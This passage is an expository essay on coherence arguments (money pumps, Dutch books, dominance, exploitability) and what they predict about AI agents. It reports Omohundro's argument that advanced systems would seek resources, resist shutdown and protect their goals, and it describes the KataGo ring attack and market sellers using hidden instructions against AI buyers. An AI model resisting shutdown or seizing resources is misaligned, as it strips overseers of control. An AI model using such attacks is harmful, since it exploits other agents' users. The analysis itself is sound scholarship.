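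Fraud doesn't always leave buyers worse off than sellers. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies markets in which only the seller knows what the buyer needs, as when a mechanic recommends a repair. When the sellers were self-interested or had no stated objective, the fraud rate often approached 100%. But competition lowered prices to 2.7 to 4.7 units in most conditions, compared with 5.2 to 5.8 in an earlier experiment with people, and the buyers almost always ended up much better off than the sellers. Competition can also make sellers lose money without anyone exploiting them. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), sellers undercut one another until they were selling below cost.

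Some losses come from bargaining badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings on their behalf. The models agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In parallel markets whose deals were not carried out, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. One ruby sold for $65 when the stronger model represented its owner and for $35 when the weaker one did. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. A seller who prefers $35 to her ruby still gains from the trade, so she suffers none of the four costs, like the thirsty traveller who overpays for water.

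### What exploitability means in a game

Game theorists use "exploitability" in another sense. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a strategy's exploitability is the difference between the best average result a player could guarantee and the average result the strategy gets against the opponent best suited to beat it:

> exploitability of s = v − min over t of u(s, t)

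Here v is the best result a player can guarantee, and u(s, t) is the average result of strategy s against strategy t.

Suppose two people play rock, paper, scissors for $1 a round. A player who chooses each move a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone, and no strategy can guarantee more. Now suppose she plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper will win half the rounds and lose a quarter, so she loses an average of 25 cents a round, which is her exploitability.

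Her preferences and credences can be coherent even though her credences don't match how her opponent plays. If she thinks her opponent is equally likely to make each move, all her moves look equally good to her. Her strategy isn't dominated, she doesn't face a sure loss because she wins whenever she plays scissors, and she hasn't been money-pumped because she has made no trades.

The best-known AI example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes programs built only to beat KataGo. They won almost every game against it, although human amateurs could easily beat them. The most effective attack led KataGo to build a ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounded and captured. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without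 a computer's help.

If both players take each colour equally often, the best win rate anyone can guarantee is 50%. A program that loses almost every game to some opponent is therefore nearly as exploitable as possible. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. These results form a cycle, but KataGo's goal of winning never changed. It lost because it misjudged certain positions.

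Correcting the misjudgement has proved difficult. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on positions constructed to contain the attack, repeated training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found new versions of the ring attack. Chu and Chu's subjects, by contrast, stopped reversing their preferences. It may be easier to make someone's preferences between two gambles consistent than to remove an error that can appear in a vast number of board positions.

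### How often incoherence was the cause

| Case | Cost measured | Main source of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and Chu | Money pump and adversarial exploitation | Reversed preferences |
| Echenique and colleagues | Money pump that nobody ran | Inconsistent purchases, or errors in the price data |
| Project Vend | Adversarial exploitation | Persuasion and poor judgement |
| Bansal and colleagues, manipulative sellers | Adversarial exploitation | False information and hidden instructions |
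| Bansal and colleagues, first offers | Shortfall from the best available purchase, including dominated choices | Poor searching and comparison |
| Wang and colleagues | Adversarial exploitation | False claims about goods |
| Project Deal | None of the four | Weaker bargaining |
| KataGo | Exploitability in the game-theoretic sense | Misjudged positions |

Only Chu and Chu's traders, who set out to look for incoherence, clearly profited from incoherence itself. We can't infer from these cases how often that happens elsewhere, because the researchers did not take a random sample of agents or of the people who might exploit them. Nobody checked for cyclic preferences in the market tests, so the tests are poor evidence that AI agents lack them. A customer who can get a tungsten cube by asking for one has no reason to work out a cycle of trades. Exploiters might try harder methods once companies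 have blocked the easy ones, and language models' inconsistent forecasts suggest that those exploiters would find incoherence they could use.

But most of the losses that AI agents suffered in these tests did not require incoherence. A perfectly coherent buyer who trusted the false listings would have paid for the same missing goods.

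## Reading a theorem for the cost it establishes

Writers who claim that incoherent agents will lose usually cite a theorem instead of cases like these. A reader can check the citation with four questions:

1. Does the result constrain credences, preferences or a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation?
2. What does it take for granted about the agent's preferences?
3. Does the statement of the theorem mention a loss? Remarks before and after the theorem don't count.
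4. If so, which of the four costs is it?

De Finetti's betting theorem constrains credences, and the cost of violating the constraint is a sure loss. Someone who cites it as a reason to have complete preferences has answered question 1 incorrectly. The complete class theorem concerns policies and weak dominance, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't support them either.

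When a theorem mentions no loss, a separate argument has to connect breaking its axioms to a loss, and the same questions apply to that argument. *Why you must maximize expected utility* first presents von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and their consequences. It then separately discusses why anyone should want to follow the axioms, and refers to an earlier essay on how violating one can turn a person into a money pump.

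### Theorems that mention no loss

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that no assignment of utilities fits the candidate with cyclic preferences. It doesn't imply that he will pay the dean $20. That conclusion came from the Upfront Money Pump, which assumes, among other things, that he looks ahead and ignores what he has already refused.

Their theorem concerns lotteries with given probabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes we can read as objective chances. Leonard Savage's theorem starts from preferences among acts with uncertain results, such as taking an umbrella, and derives the agent's probabilities and utilities from them. The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem starts from a single ranking of propositions, which includes both "I take the umbrella" and "it rains". Both theorems assume complete and transitive preferences, and show only that we can describe the agent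 as maximising expected utility.

Because probabilities appear in Savage's conclusion, some philosophers use theorems like his to argue that credences should obey the probability axioms. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, points out that these arguments, like Dutch book arguments, depend on connecting beliefs to preferences. Someone who rejects that connection can keep her incoherent credences without contradicting the theorem.

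Cox's theorem is about degrees of belief alone. If they satisfy certain rules, some rescaling turns them into probabilities. Suppose a woman reports the square of each probability, so she gives 0.25 to a fair coin landing heads and 0.25 to it landing tails. Taking square roots turns her numbers into probabilities, which is all that Cox's theorem guarantees. But if she used the original numbers as prices, a bookmaker could buy a $1 ticket on each side of the coin from her for a total of 50 cents and collect $1 however the coin landed.

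### Omohundro's derivation

According to Thornley, the claim that agents are exploitable unless they maximise expected utility goes back to Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). That paper argues that self-improving AI systems will converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work on economics. In a passage that Thornley quotes, Omohundro presents the expected utility theorem as "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". If that derivation worked, it would show that failing to maximise expected utility exposes an agent to loss, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not show.

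Thornley's first objection is that Omohundro ignores Completeness. Omohundro treats preferences without cycles as if they were transitive, and transitive preferences as if they put every option in a single order. But the coffee drinker who judges only by taste has preferences that contain no cycle and yet aren't transitive.

Transitivity isn't enough either. The person with a preferential gap has transitive preferences, but no utilities fit them, because the orange would need the same utility as both the apple and the apple with a one-cent charge.

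Thornley also objects that Omohundro ignores Continuity. Gustafsson's later work doesn't fill this gap, because for Continuity he found only an argument that is almost a money pump.

Omohundro says his argument about choices with known chances simplifies one that Green published in 1987. According to Thornley, Green assumed all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except Independence, and claimed to have given only qualified support for Independence.

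### A conjecture about dominated strategies

*Let's look for coherence theorems* responds to Thornley by giving a precise form that such a theorem might take. A player makes an endless series of moves in a game whose rules she knows. A hidden state covers everything she is uncertain about, including any future dice rolls, and she may learn more about it each turn. The state and her moves together determine the outcome. Her preferences among outcomes are transitive, but she may be unable to compare some outcomes.

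The conjecture is that every strategy that isn't weakly dominated maximises expected utility for some probabilities over the hidden states and some utilities that respect her preferences. Unlike the complete class theorem, it doesn't assume Completeness. But the same post uses a simple game to show that the conjecture is false.

The hidden state is a whole number. The player can refuse to play, in which case nothing happens, or she can name a number. If she names the hidden one, she loses, and otherwise she wins. No strategy dominates refusing, because every number she might name would lose in one state. But refusing never maximises expected utility. Let G be the utility she would gain by winning and L the utility she would give up by losing. If she names a number that has probability p of being the hidden one, her expected gain over refusing is

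> (1 − p)G − pL

This is positive whenever p is below G / (G + L). There are infinitely many numbers, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so some number has a probability that low. As long as both utilities are finite, she should be willing to name some number even if losing means death and winning means a cookie.

The result depends on there being infinitely many numbers. If there were only ten, refusing would maximise expected utility for someone who thinks the ten equally likely and considers losing more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

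According to the post, the complete class theorem proves the conjecture for games where only the first move matters. The proof also requires limits on the list of states or moves, since the player could name her number in a single move. The post leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum number of turns.

One commenter objected that someone who refuses every good bet because she might lose is passing up free money. The author replied that the theorem was supposed to prove that there are odds at all. So in an infinite game like this one, a person can fail to maximise expected utility without being even weakly dominated.

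### A theorem without trades

Wentworth and Lorell prove a more limited result in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). At each step, the agent observes the state of its world and acts, and the state and action together determine the next state. Only the final state has value. Their theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only when all final states have the same value.

Suppose a robot cart can move from any room of a house to any other each hour, but always stays where it is. Since it could move from the kitchen to the hall or back, staying put can be optimal in both rooms only if they are equally good. The same is true of every other pair of rooms, so the policy is optimal only for someone who doesn't care where the cart ends up.

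The general proof works backward from the final states, defining the value of an earlier state as the value of the best final state the agent can reach from it. If a policy chooses A over B in one situation and B over A in another, it can be optimal only if the final states it reaches from A and B are equally good. These equalities sort the final states into groups of equal value. If there is only one group, all final states must have the same value. If there are more, the policy's choices between groups never form a cycle, so we can number the groups in order and use the numbers as values.

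The cost here is that the policy is weakly dominated. If someone wants the cart in the hall, going there does better than staying put from every other room, and equally well from the hall. But staying put isn't a sure loss, since the cart may start in the hall. Nobody offers a trade either, which is why Wentworth and Lorell say that coherence isn't really about trades, adversaries or money pumps.

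The theorem's proof would fail if the agent were uncertain about the current state. Rewards along the way would make the theorem empty, because any policy is optimal if each of its steps earns a large enough reward. In the comments on the post, a reader raised a similar problem about states that record their own history. An agent that picks prize room A after entering by the front door, and room B after entering by the side door, looks inconsistent, but not if "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" count as different final states. Broome's example of the man who stays at home poses the same difficulty for money pumps.

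In the proof, inconsistent choices also count as a sign of equal value, although a preferential gap can produce them too. Suppose a woman won't swap an apple for an orange or an orange for an apple, whether or not the apple comes with a one-cent charge. By the theorem, her policy is optimal only if the orange, the apple and the apple with the charge are all equally good. Yet if these are the only swaps she can make, she never ends up with something she likes less than what she could have had.

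Wentworth and Lorell would answer that coherence is about revealed preferences, the ones shown by a system's choices, and that a system usually has these whatever other preferences it has. But then her policy is dominated only by the standard of someone who, unlike her, gives every fruit a value.

### Which costs imply which

A theorem that establishes one cost may establish another as well, but most of the steps between them fail.

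| If there was | must there have been | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A sure loss | a dominated choice? | Yes, if the agent could have refused all the bets, which would have been better in every state |
| A dominated choice | a sure loss? | No: whoever took free ticket Y instead of X still gained at least $5 |
| A sure loss | a money pump? | Only if the bets came as a sequence of offers; paying $1.10 for a certain $1 takes one purchase |
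| A money pump | a sure loss? | Only if we count the trades as bets and the charge as a payoff; a pump can also charge in time or effort |
| A sure loss | adversarial exploitation? | No: the bookmaker may pay more in fees than he wins |
| Adversarial exploitation | a sure loss? | No: a casino profits on average, though some customers win |
| A dominated choice | a money pump? | No: taking ticket Y requires no trades |
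| A money pump | a dominated plan? | Yes: refusing every offer would have led to something the agent prefers |
| A dominated choice | adversarial exploitation? | No: nobody need gain when someone takes ticket Y |
| Adversarial exploitation | a dominated choice? | No: a ticket on heads might pay, as far as the buyer knows, even if the seller has seen tails |
| A money pump | adversarial exploitation? | No: the dean could burn the money |
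| Adversarial exploitation | a money pump? | No: selling one forged painting is enough |

An agent that can refuse offers and never follows a dominated plan is safe from sure losses and money pumps, but a better-informed seller can still exploit it. A proof that an agent will choose a dominated option doesn't establish any of the other three costs.

### A penalty or a sign of a defect

Many of these results describe what would happen if someone made certain offers. There are two ways to understand why such a hypothetical loss matters.

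The cost a theorem establishes may be a loss that the agent can expect to suffer. How much it matters depends on how likely the offers are. If the candidate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a dean who would take $20 from him, his cyclic preferences cost him 2 cents on average, and revising them wouldn't be worth an hour of his time. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) treats coherence as a force on AI systems, but a loss that an agent is very unlikely to suffer would exert little force.

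Alternatively, the loss may be a sign that something is already wrong. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, defends this view of sure losses. He points out that no clever bookmaker knows our credences and can force us to bet. Even if one could, a practical problem wouldn't obviously show that our beliefs were defective as beliefs. His own argument has three steps:

- A credence sanctions certain odds as fair. Someone with credence 2/3 in rain should, other things being equal, judge a bet on rain at 2:1 odds to be fair, even if she has good reasons not to bet.
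- If someone could work out, without knowing any facts about the world, how to use a set of odds to guarantee a loss, there is something wrong with the odds.
- If a single set of beliefs sanctions all those odds, there is something wrong with the beliefs.

Christensen imagines agents who have beliefs but no preferences. They would never want to bet, but if one of them thought rain more likely than "rain or snow", its beliefs would still be flawed.

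Gustafsson takes a similar view of preferences. Under his Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, preferences that would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. A hermit with the candidate's cyclic preferences is therefore just as irrational as the candidate, even if no one will ever exploit him. The likelihood of a pump is irrelevant because, on this view, rationality can't depend on luck.

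The principle still applies only if the pump is possible and the preferences force the violation. It therefore doesn't apply to the two-trade pump for Completeness, in which the agent may keep the orange.

Weatherson reports in *Begging the Question and Bayesians* that Patrick Maher showed that Christensen's kind of argument tends to beg the question by assuming what the most interesting opponents of the probability axioms deny. Suppose the cautious bettor, who buys tickets at 40 cents but won't sell them for less than 60, says that she believes in rain to degree 0.4 and in no rain to degree 0.4. To find a Dutch book against her, we have to assume that 40 cents is also a fair price for her to sell at, which she rejects. Weatherson argues that the same criticism applies to Maher's own argument for the Bayesian view.

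*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) challenges the link between credences and bets more generally. Joachim has credence 0.6 that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 0.3 that she is an astrophysicist. If he pays £50 for a £100 ticket on the first claim and sells a £100 ticket on the second for £40, he is certain to lose at least £10. But the connection between his credences and these trades could take several forms, and each causes trouble:

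- Credences might guarantee the bets. But someone can have a credence, with all the hopes and expectations that usually go with it, and still not bet on it.
- Credences might only make the bets very likely. Suppose someone gives each of 1,000 rival possibilities a credence of 1/1,001, and each credence has an independent 99% chance of producing the matching bet. She will make all 1,000 bets only about once in 23,000 times. Even then, the fault might lie in how she responds to her credences.
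- Rationality might require or permit the bets. But if the argument shows that Joachim's credences are irrational, he should correct them before betting, and his corrected credences won't support both trades.
- Each credence might give him some reason to bet, which other reasons could outweigh. But the belief that a car is two years old is a reason to pay £5,000 for it, and the belief that it has done 200,000 miles is a reason to sell it for £500. Acting on both reasons would lose £4,500, yet there is nothing irrational about having both beliefs.

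Christensen could reply that the two beliefs about the car jointly support one price, while a single credence is enough to fix the fair price of a bet. But under Hedden's pricing rule, the price also depends on the credence in the opposite outcome. So an argument that treats the loss as a sign doesn't need a real bookmaker, but it still needs an assumption about fair prices.

### The results compared

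In this table, a "source of offers" must make the offers but need not profit from them.

| Result | Main assumptions | Cost shown | Is an adversary needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences satisfy the axioms, including Completeness and Transitivity | None | No |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief satisfy certain rules | None | No |
| De Finetti's betting theorem | The agent buys and sells at its credences and judges bets singly | Sure loss | Someone to take the other side |
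| Lewis's book against updating plans | The same, plus a settled plan and pieces of evidence that exclude one another | Sure loss | A bookmaker who knows the plan |
| Reason and colleagues' formula | The agent trades at its predictions and can cover its debts | Sure loss of a limited share of its wealth per update | A bookmaker who knows how its predictions will change |
| Dragonevskiy's formula | The agent trades at its credences, and the bookmaker can combine only certain bets | Sure loss | A bookmaker with limited powers |
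| Pettigrew's theorem | The agent maximises expected utility with its stated credences | Dominated option, unless the credences are probabilities multiplied by a constant from above 0 to 1 | No |
| Pearce's results | Numerical utilities, with finitely many options and states | Strict or weak dominance | No |
| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | Weak dominance | No |
| Scoring theorems | A strictly proper penalty that the forecaster cares about | Dominated forecast | No |
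| Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem | Narrow bracketing and a risk premium that isn't constant | Dominated combination of choices | No |
| Upfront Money Pump | Cyclic preferences; the agent looks ahead and follows its preferences at each offer | Money pump | A source of offers |
| Dougherty's pump | Cyclic preferences that don't depend on stock, and choices that don't affect one another | Money pump | A source of offers |
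| Three-Way Money Pump | Cyclic preferences | Dominated plan | No |
| Pump for other violations of Transitivity | Completeness and sensitivity to small charges | Money pump | A source of offers |
| Two-trade pump for Completeness | A preferential gap | Money pump, permitted but not forced | A source of offers |
| Four-offer pump for Completeness | A preferential gap, caution and no regard for rejected options | Money pump | A source of offers |
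| Thornley's and Petersen's policies | The agent takes account of rejected options or earlier plans | None: they offer protection from pumps for Completeness | No |
| Cubitt and Sugden's result | A formal definition of invulnerability to pumps | None: invulnerability doesn't require the usual consistency | No |
| Pumps for Independence | The agent looks ahead and follows its later preferences; one version also needs Completeness and Transitivity | Money pump | A source of offers |
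| Argument for Continuity | The other three axioms | A payment that will very probably make no difference | A source of offers |
| Jaffray's weaker commitment | Each self chooses steps from undominated plans | No money pump, but possibly a dominated plan | No |
| Negative Dominance theorem | Incomplete preferences over a rich range of outcomes | None: it shows a conflict with Independence | No |
| Eve's apple | Infinitely many choices that don't influence one another | Dominated plan, even for an expected-utility maximiser | No |
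| Logical induction | Traders have limited computing time | Unlimited exploitation ruled out, but any finite loss allowed | Yes |
| Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes | Causal decision theory | Exploitation on average; a money pump when there is a fee | A seller who predicts the buyer |
| The researcher's request | Evidential decision theory | Adversarial exploitation | A researcher who predicts the agent |
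| Laibson and Yariv's theorem | Separable preferences and free, competitive trade | None: competition prevents Dutch books | No |
| Omohundro's derivation | No cycles, with Completeness and Continuity overlooked | Exploitability claimed, but not established | An exploiter |
| The conjecture in *Let's look for coherence theorems* | Transitive preferences, not necessarily complete | Weak dominance, but the conjecture is false in general | No |
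| Wentworth and Lorell's theorem | Values on final states only, and no uncertainty | Weakly dominated policy, unless all final states are equally good | No |

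## Finding the cost that an AI risk argument needs

Some writers on AI risk use coherence arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Bales sets out the prediction as an argument with three premises. The argument concerns systems that can reason about science, business, politics and war at least roughly as well as people.

- Exploitability: an agent that violates any of the four axioms of expected utility theory would accept some series of trades that leaves it with a guaranteed loss.
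- Avoidance: advanced AI systems won't be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that a system acts as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

If the first two premises are true, advanced AI systems will satisfy all four axioms, so they will act as if they maximised expected utility. If the third is also true, this is worth knowing. Bales rejects all three premises, but he thinks weaker versions of the argument may survive.

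### Four predictions and the losses behind them

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) predicts that self-improving AI systems will remove their own irrationalities. Competitors in a market, or competing species, put pressure only on weaknesses they are already exploiting, but a system that can rewrite its own software would look for every possible weakness and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix.

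Omohundro says a system is exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. This can happen without an exploiter. In his example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis drives in circles, wasting time and energy. The cost his argument needs is therefore the cost of following a dominated plan. But he expects the system to act before it suffers the loss, so it must also care about merely possible losses.

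The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more guarded prediction in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. He expects that people won't be able to say in advance where an advanced system will be incoherent in any way that matters. He doesn't assume that the system values rationality. Someone who has spent $150 on taxis and ended up where she started can see that she has wasted money, and so can the programmers of an AI system that does the same. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he calls such behaviour a dominated strategy. His argument doesn't depend on an adversary either, because he points out that the lost money can stand for lost time, which nobody else gains.

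A different prediction is that people will be unable to trick such systems out of their resources, which would matter to anyone hoping to weaken a dangerous AI system through clever trades. The relevant cost here is adversarial exploitation. Coherence is not enough to prevent it, since the buyers who trusted false listings could have been coherent. It is also not always necessary, because an incoherent system that knew far more than any human trader might never meet one who could find its weakness.

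The most alarming prediction is that advanced systems will seek resources and resist being shut down. Omohundro argues that even a chess robot would do both unless its designers were very careful. A switched-off robot wins no more games, so being switched off is very bad by the robot's own values. More computing power and energy would help it win, and it has no built-in reason to care who gets hurt when it takes them. For similar reasons, he expects systems to protect their goals from change. If someone gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, it would start destroying what it now values.

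These steps don't depend on incoherence. Suppose the robot prefers the Spanish opening to the Italian, the Italian to the Scotch and the Scotch to the Spanish, but prefers winning with any of them to not playing. Its preferences are cyclic, yet it has as much reason to stay switched on as a robot with a consistent ranking. Allowing a shutdown may be a dominated choice for both robots, but only because of what they want.

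| Prediction | Cost that would do the work | Weakest claim that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving systems will remove their own vulnerabilities | Dominated plans, as judged by the system | The system can find its inconsistencies and expects them to cost more than the repairs |
| People won't be able to predict serious incoherence | Dominated plans that people can foresee | Training, or the system itself, removes large and foreseeable losses |
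| People won't be able to exploit such systems | Adversarial exploitation | Nobody who deals with the system can find a profitable trick before someone fixes it |
| Such systems will seek resources and resist shutdown | None that comes from incoherence | The system has a goal that resources and more running time would serve, and is competent enough to act on it |

### Why a possible loss is not enough for a forecast

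Suppose an AI system orders steel for a factory. It prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A. Its contract lets it choose a supplier only once a year, from whichever two are bidding, so it never gets the chance to pay for a series of swaps. On Gustafsson's view, its preferences are still irrational, because they would force it into a bad choice in some possible situation. But nothing has gone wrong at the factory that would lead anyone to retrain the system.

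A merely possible loss may therefore be enough to criticise an agent, but a forecast needs more. To predict that training, selection or the system itself will remove the cycle, we need to assume four things:

1. The losing situation comes up, or someone thinks of it.
2. The loss affects something that guides changes to the system, such as its score in training, the owner's profits or its own view of how well it is doing.
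3. A repair costs less than the loss.
4. The repair removes the incoherence as well as the loss.

A self-improving system could meet the first condition by imagining offers that nobody has made. It would still have to decide whether the loss was likely enough to justify the effort of a repair.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If the system starts to lose money on swaps, it could learn to stop the losses by ranking the suppliers consistently, by refusing every paid swap, or by sticking to the plan it made in January. If training rewards only profit and all three are equally profitable, training won't favor the consistent ranking.

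The four costs also differ in how likely a system is to incur them. A delivery robot with a bad plan wastes fuel whether or not anyone wants to harm it. A model with incoherent credences faces a sure loss only if someone offers the right bets and one party holds them all. Pressure from everyday waste is therefore easier to predict than pressure from people offering such bets.

### Repairing the Exploitability premise

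Bales's first premise fails for the Continuity axiom. The closest argument he finds shows only that an agent will make a fixed payment that very probably makes no difference. He considers three ways to repair the premise.

Bales doubts the assumption that advanced AI will also avoid such payments. A system built to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it, however small. Its designers might not see that as a defect.

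We could instead give up Continuity, since some formal models of agents do without it. But a model that rules out less behaviour also predicts less. Finally, we could keep Continuity as a simplification, like a physicist who ignores air resistance. Bales thinks this option deserves to be taken seriously as long as we remember that Continuity is an assumption.

The choice makes little difference to the more alarming predictions. A system that would accept any finite loss to avoid the smallest risk of some disaster could still seek resources, and might seek more than a system that satisfied the axiom.

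### The price of full immunity

The case for Avoidance is that developers will put enormous effort into making AI systems capable. People will design and improve them, markets will favour the best ones, and AI systems will help train their successors. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, this effort should remove the weakness. Bales agrees that the effort will make systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be, but he doubts that it will make them immune.

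He begins with what he admits are loose comparisons. Companies face intense competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose three directors are choosing a city for a new shop:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Rome | Leeds | Paris |
| Bob | Leeds | Paris | Rome |
| Carol | Paris | Rome | Leeds |

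Each director has a consistent ranking, but the board prefers Leeds to Paris, Paris to Rome, and Rome to Leeds, each by two votes to one. Democracies can also reverse their preferences when a new party takes office. These institutions survive, so either their losses from incoherence are small or the way they make decisions has benefits that outweigh those losses.

A board has a reason to tolerate cycles, because it has to give several people a say. An AI developer may not have that reason, but if it trained a model on the majority choices of three people like Alice, Bob and Carol, the model could learn the same cycle.

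Greater intelligence might make incoherence more likely. Bales cites research suggesting that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. A creature that notices more differences between situations can have more detailed preferences, so its preferences have more chances to conflict.

Immunity to exploitation also has limited benefits. A preference cycle can waste a system's resources even when nobody exploits it, but Bales points out that this is a reason to remove only the weaknesses that ordinary events are likely to expose. To exploit a cycle, someone must discover it, want to profit from it and have the goods to trade. If an AI system has cyclic preferences involving a rare mineral, for example, only someone who can get the mineral can exploit them. Someone who wants to cheat the system can usually use fraud, threats or better information instead, and these also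 work on coherent agents.

On the other hand, an AI system has source code, unlike a board, and Bales also mentions that an adversary might get hold of it. And if a company runs the same model for a million customers, one person who finds a sequence of trades on which the model loses could repeat it many times or publish it, so even rare weaknesses could become expensive.

Bales sets three drawbacks of pursuing coherence against these benefits. The first is that effort spent on coherence can't be used for anything else. An AI system that trades shares might gain more from understanding companies better than from removing a cycle in its preferences that nobody has noticed.

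The second is computation. An agent that kept track of 30 independent yes-or-no questions would have to consider 2³⁰ combinations of answers, which is over a billion. Exact expected utility calculations soon become impossible when an agent describes the world in detail. A system that always acted as if it did the calculations would still have to solve the same problem somehow. The agent can use a coarser description of the world and lose information, or it can approximate, in which case it may be incoherent in some cases.

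The third cost arises when an AI system designs its successor. Suppose the steel-buying system, which prefers supplier A to B, B to C and C to A, builds a successor that ranks A first, B second and C third. The successor will pay extra to get A instead of C. The original system prefers C, so by its standards the successor pays more for a worse result. A successor that dropped one of the other two preferences instead would cause a similar problem. This assumes that the original system cares about which steel the factory gets, not just about its own choices.

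Bales concludes that full immunity probably isn't worth what it takes to achieve. He still thinks the development of advanced AI will push it towards behaving like an agent immune to exploitation, most strongly in common situations and in those where exploitation is a serious risk. That is enough to predict that a company's purchasing system won't keep paying to swap the same three contracts in a circle, but it gives us little reason to expect consistency in decisions that come up once in a century.

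### Incoherence that people can foresee

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that advanced AI systems will be fully coherent either. He agrees that perfect coherence takes too much computation. For example, suppose a system assigns a difficult theorem a probability of 0.5. Someone then asks how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true. The lemma suggests a proof, so the system assigns this a probability of 0.8. The answers conflict, because the theorem and the lemma can't be more likely to both be true than the theorem is on its own. The system changed its answer after more reasoning, without any new evidence about the world.

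Yudkowsky predicts that people won't be able to foresee any large violation of this kind. He gives two reasons on Arbital. If people can work out in advance that a violation will occur, the system has enough computing power to work it out too. And if the violation is important enough for people to care about, it probably does enough damage to be worth removing.

This is easier to defend than Bales's Avoidance premise, because it allows for incoherence that is hidden or too expensive to fix. Yudkowsky also lists several ways in which it could fail:

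- Some incoherence may do no damage, in which case the system has no reason to spend anything on removing it.
- The process that makes a system capable may overlook a particular kind of incoherence, and the system may tolerate it too.
- Developers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of hardware, and prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents.
- There may be a better way to make decisions than expected utility theory, which nobody has discovered yet.

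KataGo gives some reason to doubt that training removes every weakness people can find. Even after people had learned the ring attack, further training didn't stop new versions of it. KataGo misjudged a position rather than violating an axiom, so this isn't a direct counterexample. But the mistake was foreseeable and damaging, and the developers were trying to remove it. A defender of Yudkowsky's view could answer that KataGo can't study its own weaknesses and so isn't optimised in the relevant way.

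Being unable to predict an agent's mistakes also doesn't by itself justify treating the agent as if it made none. An editor who can't predict which words a typist will misspell still needs to proofread. Yudkowsky identifies this inference as an assumption and says he doesn't yet know of a relevant case where it fails. It could fail if an advanced system's inconsistencies were common but random.

He also warns developers not to rely on a system becoming coherent unless they have other safeguards in case it doesn't. In his general essay on Arbital, he describes its arguments for expected utility as informal and cites Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for weighting utilities by probabilities. That theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't explain why an AI system would acquire them.

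### Pressure from inside, from makers and from rivals

Grace argues that coherence arguments describe a real but resistible force on AI systems. She suggests that it could act in three ways: an incoherent system may have a reason to change itself, its makers may have a reason to change it, and coherent systems may outcompete it.

Her example of the first is an assistant that buys a gym membership for its user. It chooses the basic membership at $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes. It then accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that doesn't allow morning visits, although the $5 membership had no such limit. If the assistant wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, it has followed a dominated plan and has a reason to behave differently.

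Each of Grace's three routes depends on a somewhat different loss. The assistant will reform itself only if the result is worse by its own preferences, but its makers may reform it if the result is worse by theirs. An assistant that simply enjoyed agreeing to offers would not object to the $6 membership, but its user would. Competition removes a mistake only if it actually puts the assistant at a disadvantage to its rivals, so it won't remove one that every assistant on the market makes.

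Grace also argues that more coherent systems will tend to be more goal-directed, meaning that they consistently push the world towards certain outcomes. A company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities may expand into textiles under one and cut everything outside its main business under the next. It would have achieved more by following any one of them throughout. Likewise, an AI system that sometimes works for a result and sometimes against it has less effect than one that consistently works for it.

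She thinks reform usually leaves a system close to where it started. Suppose a system will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, depending on how the question comes up. It is more likely to settle on a fixed rate of twelve than to develop an unrelated goal. So if developers start with a system that cares about money or clicks, becoming coherent will probably make it pursue money or clicks more efficiently.

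Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the force is. Humans still violate the axioms after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. It also isn't clear that coherence arguments apply to a system that has only behavioral tendencies and nothing like preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) sums up the position as "non-zero pressure", which doesn't imply that advanced systems must be coherent or goal-directed.

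Bales and Grace disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bales denies that the pressure will make AI systems immune to exploitation, and Grace doesn't claim that it will. Evidence about the pressure's strength would settle how much it matters.

### Evidence from language models

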